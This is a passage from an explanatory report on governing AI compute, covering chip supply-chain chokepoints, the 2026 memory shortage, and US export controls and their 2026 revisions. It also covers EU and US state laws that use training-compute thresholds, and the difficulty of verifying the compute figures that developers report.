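| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | Nearly all CoWoS; about 70,000 wafers a month at end of 2025 | 2 to 3 years | Taiwan; US, through American machines |
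| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon (US); Huawei (China) | Nvidia: $107.6 billion in a quarter of 2026; Google: about 800,000 TPUs in a quarter | 2 to 3 years | US; China over Huawei |
| Cloud operation | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle (US) | 71 percent of AI compute at end of 2025 | Weeks for a small customer, years for a leading developer | US; the host country |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron (Taiwan); Dell, Supermicro (US) | Foxconn claims about 40 percent of AI servers | Under a year | Taiwan, US, other countries with plants |

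EUV lithography and leading-edge fabrication are the clearest chokepoints, since each has one dominant source and no quick substitute. Chip design is less of a chokepoint, and server assembly is not one. Most of the alternatives to Nvidia are also American, so the US government loses little authority when Google or Amazon takes business from Nvidia. It loses some when customers turn to Huawei, although Huawei has had to rely on less advanced factories in China.

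The chain also has narrow points that get less attention. Ajinomoto, a Japanese company best known for food seasoning, makes nearly all of the insulating film used in the base of high-performance processors. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026), a University of Cambridge study, lists 137 elements in the AI supply chain. A third of them do not appear in any of the 117 policy documents it examined.

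### Which government can give the orders?

Government authority over the supply chain is harder to map than market share. Liu and Turobov distinguish the country where a supplier has its headquarters from the country where the work happens. Swiss companies, for example, supply nine elements of the AI supply chain, but only one of these activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese firms supply one element, while four are produced in Vietnam. They warn that the presence of a headquarters or factory in a country does not prove that its government controls what happens there.

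A government may also have power over a company whose headquarters and factories are outside its territory. In 2020 the United States stopped TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei, then one of TSMC's largest customers. TSMC was a Taiwanese company with its advanced factories in Taiwan, but it used American equipment, and the US government extended its export rules to chips made for Huawei with such equipment.

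ASML is also subject to two governments. The Dutch government licenses its exports and has never let it ship an EUV machine to China. The United States pressed the Dutch to block those shipments, and it has its own leverage because ASML makes the machine's light source in San Diego.

The United States therefore has unusually strong but incomplete control over the supply chain. It has direct authority over most chip designers, the main design software, many of the chipmaking machines and the largest cloud companies. For EUV machines, fabrication and most HBM, it needs help from the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, or has to reach their companies through the American technology they use. Farrell and Newman's condition that a state must have jurisdiction over a hub is easy to apply to SWIFT, which is based in one place. It is harder to apply to AI chips, because several governments can each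 stop production and no country can make the chips alone.

### The memory shortage of 2026

The stage with the fewest suppliers has not always been the one that limited production. In 2025 the four largest American chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used only about 12 percent of the world's most advanced processor wafers, according to Epoch AI. They could get more by outbidding the makers of phones and laptops. But by the second half of the year they were already buying nearly all the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so there was little more to take from other buyers.

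By May 2026 SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron had effectively sold out of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and Epoch AI expected the shortage to last through 2027. Newer chips had made it worse by using more memory. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, about twice the 141 gigabytes in its older H200. The four designers spent $52 billion on chip components in 2025, up from $22 billion in 2024, and HBM accounted for two-thirds of the increase.

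Ordinary DRAM, the memory used in phones and PCs, became scarce too. HBM is also made of DRAM, and Micron has said that storing the same amount of data in HBM takes about three times as much wafer area as in standard memory. Converting production to HBM therefore reduces the supply of ordinary DRAM. According to Counterpoint Research, the whole DRAM market was 385 percent larger in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Factories could not have increased output nearly fivefold in that time, so higher prices must explain most of the growth.

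Some buyers reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and even for the EUV machines to go in them. But a new memory factory takes years to build and bring to full production, so no payment in 2026 could produce one that year. This physical limit slows AI growth without stopping it. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in November that the computing power of newly sold AI chips was still doubling every nine months.

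The leading developers have so far grown faster than the total chip supply by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI points out that this cannot continue once OpenAI, Anthropic and a few others use most of the world's AI chips. Their computing power can then increase only as fast as factories produce more. Processors may be the next constraint. TSMC's most advanced lines were already full in the second quarter of 2026, and Nvidia's new Rubin chips use a more advanced process than their predecessors.

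The shortage gave no government control over AI. Memory makers decided who got supplies, mostly through prices and long-term contracts, and a developer that governments considered reckless could buy as easily as a careful one if it paid as much. South Korea's government has authority over the two largest HBM suppliers, Samsung and SK Hynix, but to use it, the government would have to pass or apply a rule, find out who the final users were and accept the cost to companies on which the country's economy depends. Along with TSMC, the two are the most valuable companies in Asia that are not state-owned.

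In December 2024, Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), worth about $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers. New American restrictions then effectively closed that market. Chinese companies appear to have anticipated the restrictions. Buyers other than the four American chip designers took about 38 percent of the world's HBM in the last quarter of 2024, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* links to reports of Chinese stockpiling.

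Scarcity probably made the restrictions easier to impose, because American demand soon absorbed what Chinese customers could no longer buy. That demand also meant that the restrictions changed who received high-bandwidth memory (HBM) without reducing how much the world used. To slow AI everywhere, a government would have to limit production or cap how much all buyers could have.

### Who owns the installed chips, and where are they?

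Researchers compare AI chips in "H100-equivalents," based on how many simple operations each chip can do per second. Companies rarely publish exact sales, so the totals are uncertain. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the high end of most estimates is about twice the low end.

Google is the largest owner of AI compute, with about a quarter of all that has been sold since 2022. Three-quarters of Google's share comes from its own TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?* The other hyperscalers mostly use Nvidia's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, own very little of the compute they use. As of early 2026, OpenAI rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud specialist CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. A government that wanted to know how much compute those two developers used could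 therefore ask a handful of cloud companies.

Most of the chips are in the United States. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of large AI computing clusters, found that the United States had about 75 percent of the clusters' total performance and China had 15 percent. Britain, Germany and Japan, which have long been strong in scientific supercomputing, had marginal shares.

A later study by Epoch AI reached a similar result with a different method. It tracked chips through customs records, which is possible because Taiwan packages nearly all advanced chips, and added the chips China makes for itself. Bogaart and colleagues reported that, by this count, 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China. The American share of new compute rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to the journalist 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成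 加速拉大與中國差距*. China had about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number, but many were weaker models.

These figures may understate China's share, since customs records do not show smuggled chips arriving there. But smuggling would have to be enormous to close the gap. There is a similar gap between the largest data centers. Huawei's AI data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to a report listed in Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

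Large AI data centers are easy to find, but they account for a minority of the world's AI compute. In July 2026, more than 60 very large ones were in operation or under construction, three of them in China. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported that their combined capacity was the equivalent of about 12 million H100s, or roughly 27 percent of deployed AI compute. A regulator that watched only those sites would see the places best suited to the biggest training runs but miss most of the world's AI chips.

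A company in one country can also train a model on chips in another, because many of the clusters in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* are available over the internet. American cloud companies build data centers abroad, where the host government controls the land, permits and electricity, but the United States has authority over the companies and can refuse to license more chips.

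## How do export controls on AI chips work?

An export control requires a seller to get the government's permission before sending certain goods abroad. For AI chips, that permission is a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department. A company that ships without a required license can face heavy fines, and people who do so deliberately can go to prison for up to 20 years.

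Congress gave BIS this power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and let the agency decide which goods to restrict. BIS can put a rule into effect immediately and ask for comments afterwards. It has changed its rules on AI chips every year since 2022.

### From classification to license

The seller first classifies the chip. BIS publishes a list of controlled goods with a code for each type. The most powerful AI chips have the code 3A090, and computers that contain them have the code 4A090.

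The seller then checks the destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, and the most important one for AI chips is D:5. It includes more than 20 countries under an American arms embargo, among them China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS treats Macau the same way. Nvidia can sell an H100 to a British company without a license, but it needs one to sell the same chip to a company in Shanghai.

The controls can depend on who owns a buyer as well as where it is located. Since November 2023, sellers have needed a license for any buyer whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in a D:5 country or Macau, according to *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026), a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. A Chinese company therefore cannot avoid the controls by ordering through a Singapore subsidiary. BIS also keeps an "Entity List" of particular companies, such as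 Huawei, and restricts some uses, such as building supercomputers in China.

If the sale needs a license, the seller applies to BIS, which consults other departments, including Defense and State. BIS publishes a review policy for each kind of application. A "presumption of denial" means it refuses nearly all of them, and "case-by-case review" means it weighs each one. The review policy matters as much as the list of controlled goods, because an administration can open or close a market by changing the policy without changing the technical limits.

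BIS can also inform a company by letter that a particular product now needs a license, without publishing a rule. Nvidia and AMD received such letters about their best chips in August 2022, several weeks before the first general controls.

### How BIS measures a chip

The main test is a chip's total processing performance, or TPP, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) made the basis of the chip rules:

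TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the numbers

The bit length is how many binary digits the chip uses to store each number. An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800.

The bit length is in the formula because a chip can work faster on shorter, less precise numbers. The H100 does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, twice as many as on 16-bit ones. Multiplying by 8 instead of 16 gives the same TPP, so a manufacturer cannot change the result by advertising a different kind of arithmetic. If the results differ, the highest one counts. (The regulation states the formula as twice the number of "multiply-accumulate" operations times the bit length. Each of these is a multiplication and an addition, so the answer is the same.)

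Like MTOPS, the metric the United States used in the 1990s, TPP measures a chip's theoretical maximum performance. It does not measure how fast the chip reads its memory or exchanges data with other chips, and chip designers have taken advantage of both omissions.

### Chips designed to fit the limits

The controls of October 7, 2022 covered a chip only if it met two thresholds. Its score on the measure BIS later named total processing performance (TPP) had to be at least 4,800, and it had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to share results constantly, so the data-transfer threshold was a sensible response to clustering, which had made the computer controls of the 1990s ineffective.

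Nvidia's A100 narrowly met both limits, with a TPP of 4,992 and links of 600 gigabytes a second. Within weeks the company was offering Chinese customers the A800, the same chip with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. It later modified the H100 in the same way to make the H800. Both new chips could do as many calculations per second as the originals, and a buyer could still connect thousands of them.

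In October 2023 BIS removed link speed from its criteria, so the A800 and H800 now needed licenses. It also added lower TPP limits for chips with a high "performance density," which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. Without these limits, buyers could have gotten the same computing power from a larger number of small chips. The new rule extended the license requirement to more than 40 other countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, to stop chips from reaching China through them. It also covered a gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 4090, so Nvidia made a slightly slower version for China.

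For a chip as large as the H100, the new limits amounted to a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,400. The next chip Nvidia designed for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Position under the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 4,992 | Controlled since October 2022 |
| Nvidia A800 | 312 | 4,992 | Slower links; controlled since October 2023 |
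| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 15,824 | Controlled since October 2022 |
| Nvidia H800 | 989 | 15,824 | Slower links; controlled since October 2023 |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | Under the 2023 limits; needed a license from April 2025 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 15,824 | Case-by-case review for China since January 2026 |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | 20,912 | Case-by-case review for China since January 2026 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | Presumption of denial for China |

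The H20 had less than a sixth of the H100's TPP, but it could read its memory faster, at 4,000 gigabytes a second compared with 3,350. Inference with a large model requires repeatedly reading the model's weights from memory, and the processor often has to wait for them. The H20 was therefore poor for training but good for inference, a difference the 2023 limits did not take into account.

Chip designers can see from a published limit exactly what is still legal. BIS could respond to chips designed around the limit only by changing it, and each time the companies had about a year of sales before it did. A vaguer rule would be harder to design around, but sellers would also be less sure whether they were breaking it.

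### Chips made outside the United States

AI chips can be shipped from TSMC's factories in Taiwan to Shanghai without entering the United States. BIS controls such shipments through the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, American export law can cover a foreign-made product if its maker used certain American technology or software to produce it. The law can also cover a product if even one essential machine in the factory was made with such technology, including a machine that only tests the finished product.

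American companies are among the very few suppliers of some essential chipmaking machines, so a factory cannot easily avoid the rule by buying only from other countries. Practically every advanced chip in the world is therefore a "direct product" of American technology. The concentration of the equipment industry thus gives the US government authority over chipmaking, even though most chip factories are abroad.

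BIS can enforce this rule without sending inspectors to Taiwan, because TSMC needs American machines, spare parts, software and customers, and would risk losing them if it ignored the rule. BIS can also impose fines. In 2023 Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling Huawei more than 7 million hard drives that it had made outside the United States with equipment covered by the rule.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote one version of the foreign direct product rule for Huawei in 2020 and another for advanced chips in October 2022. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (December 2024) extended the rule to chipmaking machines and introduced the restrictions on high-bandwidth memory. A foreign machine could now fall under American law because it contained a single chip made with American technology, as almost all modern machines do.

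The 2024 rule exempted machines shipped from the Netherlands, Japan and other countries that BIS considered to have adequate controls of their own. The Dutch and Japanese controls, which do not name China, followed an understanding that both governments reached with the Biden administration in January 2023. Since July 2023, Japan has required licenses for 23 types of chipmaking equipment, with simpler procedures for exports to about 40 friendly countries. In September 2023, the Netherlands began to require licenses for ASML's more advanced immersion machines, the generation before EUV, which can print quite fine patterns by exposing each layer several times.

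American officials wanted stricter Dutch controls. In October 2023 the United States used its own law to restrict sales of two older ASML models to advanced Chinese factories. The Dutch government took over licensing for those models in September 2024, and in April 2025 it extended its controls to some measuring and inspection equipment. The threat of American action probably made it easier for Dutch officials to adopt their own controls, since ASML would have faced restrictions either way.

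A chip factory also has trouble obeying the rules because it works from a customer's design and may not know what the chip is for or who is really behind the order. In January 2025 BIS told factories to presume that an advanced processor was a controlled AI chip unless they could show otherwise. A notice by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) lists the ways to overcome this presumption, such as using a designer or packaging company that BIS has approved.

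### The AI Diffusion Rule

By the end of 2024 the controls covered China, its companies abroad and some countries through which chips might reach it. In its last week in office, the Biden administration tried to extend them to the whole world. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, divided countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close partners could buy chips freely, and China and other embargoed countries remained barred from buying them. More than 100 countries in between, including India, Poland and Singapore, would have had quotas.

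*BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the law firm Perkins Coie, puts each country's total quota at 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s. A country could double its quota by giving the US government certain assurances. Small orders did not count toward the quota, and a company that met strict security conditions could apply for a separate allowance.

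The rule also controlled the unpublished weights of the most advanced AI models. Without this control, a company that could not export 50,000 chips might have exported a model trained on them instead.

The Diffusion Rule was the closest any government has come to rationing AI compute worldwide. Chipmakers and several of the countries facing quotas objected strongly. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, according to an update to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

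The replacement took 18 months, and the Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations in the meantime. It had absorbed some earlier requirements, including the one for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, and it was unclear whether the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still enforced them. In guidance dated May 31, 2026, BIS said that sellers still needed licenses to sell to those subsidiaries, but that legitimate data centers that had received chips without the required license could keep using them for the time being (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

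### The H20 and the H200

While the status of the Diffusion Rule was unresolved, the Trump administration changed its policy on sales to China several times. In April 2025 it told Nvidia by letter that it needed a license to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched the H20's memory or interconnect speed. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, largely for chips it could no longer sell. In July the administration said it would grant the licenses, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from such sales. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's total processing performance (TPP).

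The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had not changed its technical limits during this time. The H200 still needed a license, so the administration only had to become willing to grant one. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made the change in policy official on January 15, moving applications for some chips bound for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

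To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The AMD MI325X falls just below both limits, with a TPP of 20,912 and a memory speed of about 6,000. Nvidia's B200 is well above both. The limit on memory speed reflects BIS's experience with the H20, which had fast memory but complied with earlier limits on processing power.

The seller must also meet conditions meant to put American buyers first. The chip must already be on sale in the United States, and the exports must not delay any American order or take factory capacity from chips for American customers. Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped for use in the United States.

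An independent American laboratory must test the chips in the United States to confirm that they are no more powerful than the seller claims, though the law firm Pillsbury notes that the laboratory may test a sample from each batch. Chips made in Taiwan must therefore travel to the United States before they go to China, which exposes them to a 25 percent tariff that Trump announced the day before the rule took effect.

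The Chinese buyer has to keep the chips physically secure and check who remotely uses them. The application must list any remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or several other countries, or whose parent companies are there. Enforcing these conditions depends heavily on the buyer's honesty, because BIS has limited means of checking what happens inside a Chinese data center.

BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' operations outside China. A Chinese company might therefore get permission to install H200s in Shanghai but would almost certainly be refused the same chips for its data center in Malaysia, even though American officials could probably inspect them more easily there.

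### Rented chips and the rule of November 2026

A Chinese company could use chips in Malaysia by renting them from a Malaysian company that had bought them legally. BIS had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein. Cloud computing was a small business then. After 2022, the opinions meant that a company could use chips over the internet that BIS would not let it import.

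A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts this practice, known as remote access. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which is unusual for an export control. The title uses "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence" because an executive order tells agencies to use the new term, as Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026) explains.

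The rule restricts chip exports based on who will rent the chips, but it does not redefine renting as exporting. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller anywhere in the world needs a license if it knows that the chips are going to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. Computing power is significant if it exceeds 12 million TPP in total.

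The limit of 12 million TPP allows about 760 H100s, at 15,824 TPP each, or about 330 B200s, which would fill fewer than five of Nvidia's 72-chip cabinets. This is very little for frontier AI. At the speed Sastry and colleagues assumed, 760 H100s would take almost three years to train GPT-4, a model from 2023.

The limit applies to the combined computing power of "linked data centers," meaning sites networked to share work and data as one system, so an operator cannot avoid it by spreading chips over several buildings. But it does not seem to apply to the total a Chinese company rents from separate, unconnected operators, so a company could perhaps rent 700 H100s from each of ten operators. It would struggle to train one large model on them, because the chips would have to exchange data constantly over long distances. Inference would be much easier, because each group of chips could run its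 own copy of the model. The limit is therefore likely to hinder training more than inference, which fits the rule's stated aim of stopping companies in these countries from training advanced models on American chips.

The control still applies after the first sale. If a data center operator buys chips for European customers and later decides to rent out chips totaling more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese company, it may need a license for the new use. The rule also removes an exemption that normally keeps foreign products outside American export law if American parts make up only a small share of their value. For data centers covered by the new control, a server that contains a restricted American chip needs a license however small the chip's share of the price.

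Much of the work falls on sellers, who must find out who their customers' customers are. In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot protect itself by not asking. Morrison Foerster refers to an exception for commercial "recommender" systems. The exception would presumably help companies such as ByteDance, which still owns TikTok outside the United States, keep recommending videos to users abroad.

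The new control does not appear to cover chips that stay inside the United States, such as those shipped from a factory in Arizona to a data center in Virginia, because BIS regulates exports and transfers of goods abroad.

Some data centers were already renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies when the rule appeared. They have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions." Those restrictions would affect only future purchases, since the chips an operator already has will keep working. A company that plans to keep expanding therefore has good reason to comply, but less so if it is content with its existing chips. The rule also includes claims, which Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable," about whether earlier rental arrangements were legal.

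The rule separately requires licenses for AI chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had found a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips sent there would end up elsewhere. Buyers with an American headquarters or parent company are exempt, though the seller must report the shipments to BIS every month. Microsoft can therefore equip a data center in Malaysia without a license, while a Malaysian competitor needs one. The rule also gives chip factories fewer ways to show that a processor ordered by certain foreign designers is not an AI chip.

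Finally, the rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the country quotas and the controls on model weights. BIS had never enforced the quotas, so in practice the controls became tighter. A Malaysian company that could buy AI chips without an American license in October 2026 needed one by the end of November. In *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, Gayed (2026), an investment writer, called the repeal "one of the largest deregulatory reversals in modern technology policy." That is fair as a comparison of the two texts, since the old rule would have set quotas for more than 100 countries and the new one adds license requirements for only five.

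BIS also kept a less noticed change from the Diffusion Rule, under which the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips applies to shipments to any country. This allows the United States to require a license when a chip goes from Taiwan to Brazil.

The rule is "interim final," which means it is already in force but may still change. BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster expects the 12 million limit and the method of adding up linked data centers to be important to the industry.

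### The bills before Congress

BIS and the president made nearly all of these decisions without a vote in Congress. Two bills would reduce their freedom. By early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach both to the annual defense bill, but neither had become law.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would treat exports of advanced AI chips to China and other adversaries somewhat like arms sales. As introduced, it would require the administration to notify Congress before licensing such an export, and Congress would have 30 days to vote to block it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by a large majority in January 2026, a week after BIS eased its policy on the H200. The power to block sales might be weak in practice, because the president could veto Congress's decision and Congress has never managed to stop an arms sale by this procedure. But an administration that had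 to announce each sale in advance would find it harder to change policy by letter, as it did with the H20.

The MATCH Act would press allied governments to align their restrictions on chipmaking machines with American ones by a deadline. If they did not, the United States would apply its own rules to their companies' machines. The Netherlands and Japan would then lose much of the benefit of the exemption they received in 2024, and ASML could need American permission for sales to China that the Dutch government allows.

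## What can a government require of data centers at home, and which harms does that reach?

BIS controls what leaves the United States. A company that installs 100,000 chips in Texas needs no export license for them, so a government that wants to know what the data center is doing or limit it has to use domestic law. The main AI laws that deal with computing use compute thresholds for training runs.

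### The thresholds in law

| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the European Commission; test the model and reduce its risks; report serious incidents | Commission can enforce since August 2, 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations; fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework and a report on each released model; report critical incidents, usually within 15 days | In force since January 1, 2026 |
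| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Nearly the same as California | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| US executive order of October 2023 | 10²⁶ operations | Report training plans, test results and very large computing clusters | Revoked January 20, 2025 |

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk." Its developer must evaluate the model, including by attacking it, according to activeMind.legal's copy of *Article 55*. The developer must also secure the model against theft. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold poses no such risk, and the Commission can add a model below it to the category. A lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP helps determine which models count as general-purpose. Developers of those models have lighter duties, such as publishing a summary of the training data.

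The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents, test a model itself, order changes or have the model withdrawn from the market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). A developer with €20 billion in turnover would risk a fine of up to €600 million. For now, the AI Office prefers to start with what the Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" with developers.

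American states require less. Most of SB 53's requirements apply only to companies that pass both the compute and the revenue tests, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains. These companies must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, but the state doesn't prescribe what the framework has to achieve. Before passing the bill, legislators removed independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

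A bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments signed in March 2026 replaced much of it with California's language, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Illinois has enacted a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California, at least, has no law setting a safety standard that a model must meet before release (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026).

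The federal government has no equivalent. President Trump signed an order in mid-2026 that set up only voluntary reviews of new frontier models, Roll Call (2026) reported. A House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would use the 10²⁶ threshold and require independent assessments. Its sponsors introduced it in July 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

These laws require a developer to describe or manage risks, but they don't limit how much compute it can use. California's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, was introduced on December 7, 2026. It would limit the share of computing that a company could devote to AI research and development, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *RTFB*. He supports the bill and expects serious objections to it.

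### From operations to chips

A threshold in FLOP can be converted into a number of chips if the length of the training run is known. At 40 percent of its maximum speed, an H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, or 3.1 × 10²¹ in 90 days, so reaching 10²⁶ in that time takes about 32,500 chips. Sastry and colleagues assumed 30 percent, which would raise the number to about 43,000, but Meta reported 38 to 43 percent when it trained Llama 3.1 in 2024.

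| Threshold | H100s for 90 days | B200s for 90 days | Power for the H100s, without cooling | Rental cost of the H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | 33 | 14 | 40 kilowatts | $400,000 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,250 | 1,430 | 4 megawatts | $39 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,500 | 14,300 | 41 megawatts | $390 million |

The power and cost columns scale up Sastry and colleagues' figures for a cluster of 20,000 chips and for rental prices.

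Before training starts, a newcomer planning a run of 10²⁶ FLOP has to order tens of thousands of chips, find a building and arrange enough electricity for a town. According to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, the first model to pass that threshold was Grok 3, released in February 2025. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, trained it in a former appliance factory in Memphis. The city's chamber of commerce had announced the project in June 2024, eight months before the release. xAI brought in gas turbines rather than wait for a full grid connection, but these were visible too. In 2025 environmental lawyers published aerial images showing 35 of them at the site, when the company had applied for permits for 15.

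Established companies give much less warning. The 60 or so very large data centers that Liang described have an average capacity of about 200,000 H100s. One of them could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about two weeks, with no new purchase or construction. An observer could tell that the owner was able to cross the threshold, but not whether it was doing so.

Training runs at the EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP are even harder to monitor from outside. A 90-day run of that size on B200 chips needs about 20 of Nvidia's 72-chip cabinets, which would fit in one room of an ordinary data center.

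European law therefore relies on the developer to report in advance. The European Commission's *Article 52* gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission after its model passes the threshold "or it becomes known that it will be met." PPC Land quotes the Commission's reasoning that developers allocate computing to a large training run well in advance and so can foresee passing the threshold.

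SB 53 requires no such notice. Its definition of a frontier developer includes a company that has only "initiated the training" of a large enough model, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the statute. But the report on a particular model is due only when the company releases that model. California does receive some information before release, because large developers must regularly send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

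### Counting users instead

The EU's main law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act (DSA), places its heaviest duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. After the Commission designates such a service, the service has four months to start complying. It must make a yearly assessment of the risks it creates, reduce those risks, pay for an outside audit and give researchers access to data. The maximum fine is 6 percent of worldwide turnover.

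Facebook was 19 years old when the Commission made its first designations in April 2023. A compute threshold can apply before a product has any users, or even before it exists. That early timing matters if a model could cause harm during testing or if thieves could steal it before release, but it matters less for a rumor or an addictive feed, which does little damage without an audience.

User numbers indicate fairly directly how much harm a platform can do, whereas training compute only suggests what a model may be capable of. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call training compute an "imperfect proxy" but the most suitable one currently available. The relationship between compute and capability also changes as training methods improve.

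The two kinds of rule now overlap. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, well above the DSA's threshold. The AI Office also supervises AI systems built into designated platforms, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

### Companies report their own numbers

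Under both European laws, companies do their own counting, though outsiders have some means of checking user numbers. Pornhub reported 33 million monthly EU users in 2023, below the DSA's threshold, but the Commission investigated and designated it anyway.

A developer gives the Commission its own estimate of the compute it used and explains the method. The estimate should be accurate to within 30 percent, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025). A developer could therefore make an honest estimate of 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a run that took 1.1 × 10²⁵, and conclude that it didn't have to notify the Commission.

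The guidelines allow two methods for estimating training compute. One multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their maximum speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The other uses the model's design: training takes about six operations (FLOP) for each parameter (one of the model's internal numbers) and each token (a word or part of a word) in the data. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the design method gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta also reported 30.8 million chip-hours on H100s, which at 40 percent of peak speed comes to 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The results differ by about 16 percent, so a regulator with both sets of figures could catch a developer lying about its compute by a large margin.

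But Meta supplied all of those figures itself. An independent check would need records from someone else, such as the cloud company's bills or the chipmaker's sales. Even these would not be enough, because the guidelines exclude failed experiments and most testing from the total, so an auditor would also need to know what each block of chip-hours was for. Google trains its models on its own chips in its own data centers, so an auditor would have no cloud company's bills to check its figures against.

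California's law requires the California Department of Technology to recommend any changes to the threshold by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. The department must consider, among other things, whether people outside a company can verify who is covered. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, describes the law's approach as trusting companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence while government bodies check the claims. It concludes that California still needs to strengthen its system for checking those claims. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies for recommendations on mandatory independent verification, auditors placed inside companies and emergency shutdown powers, according to Moses.

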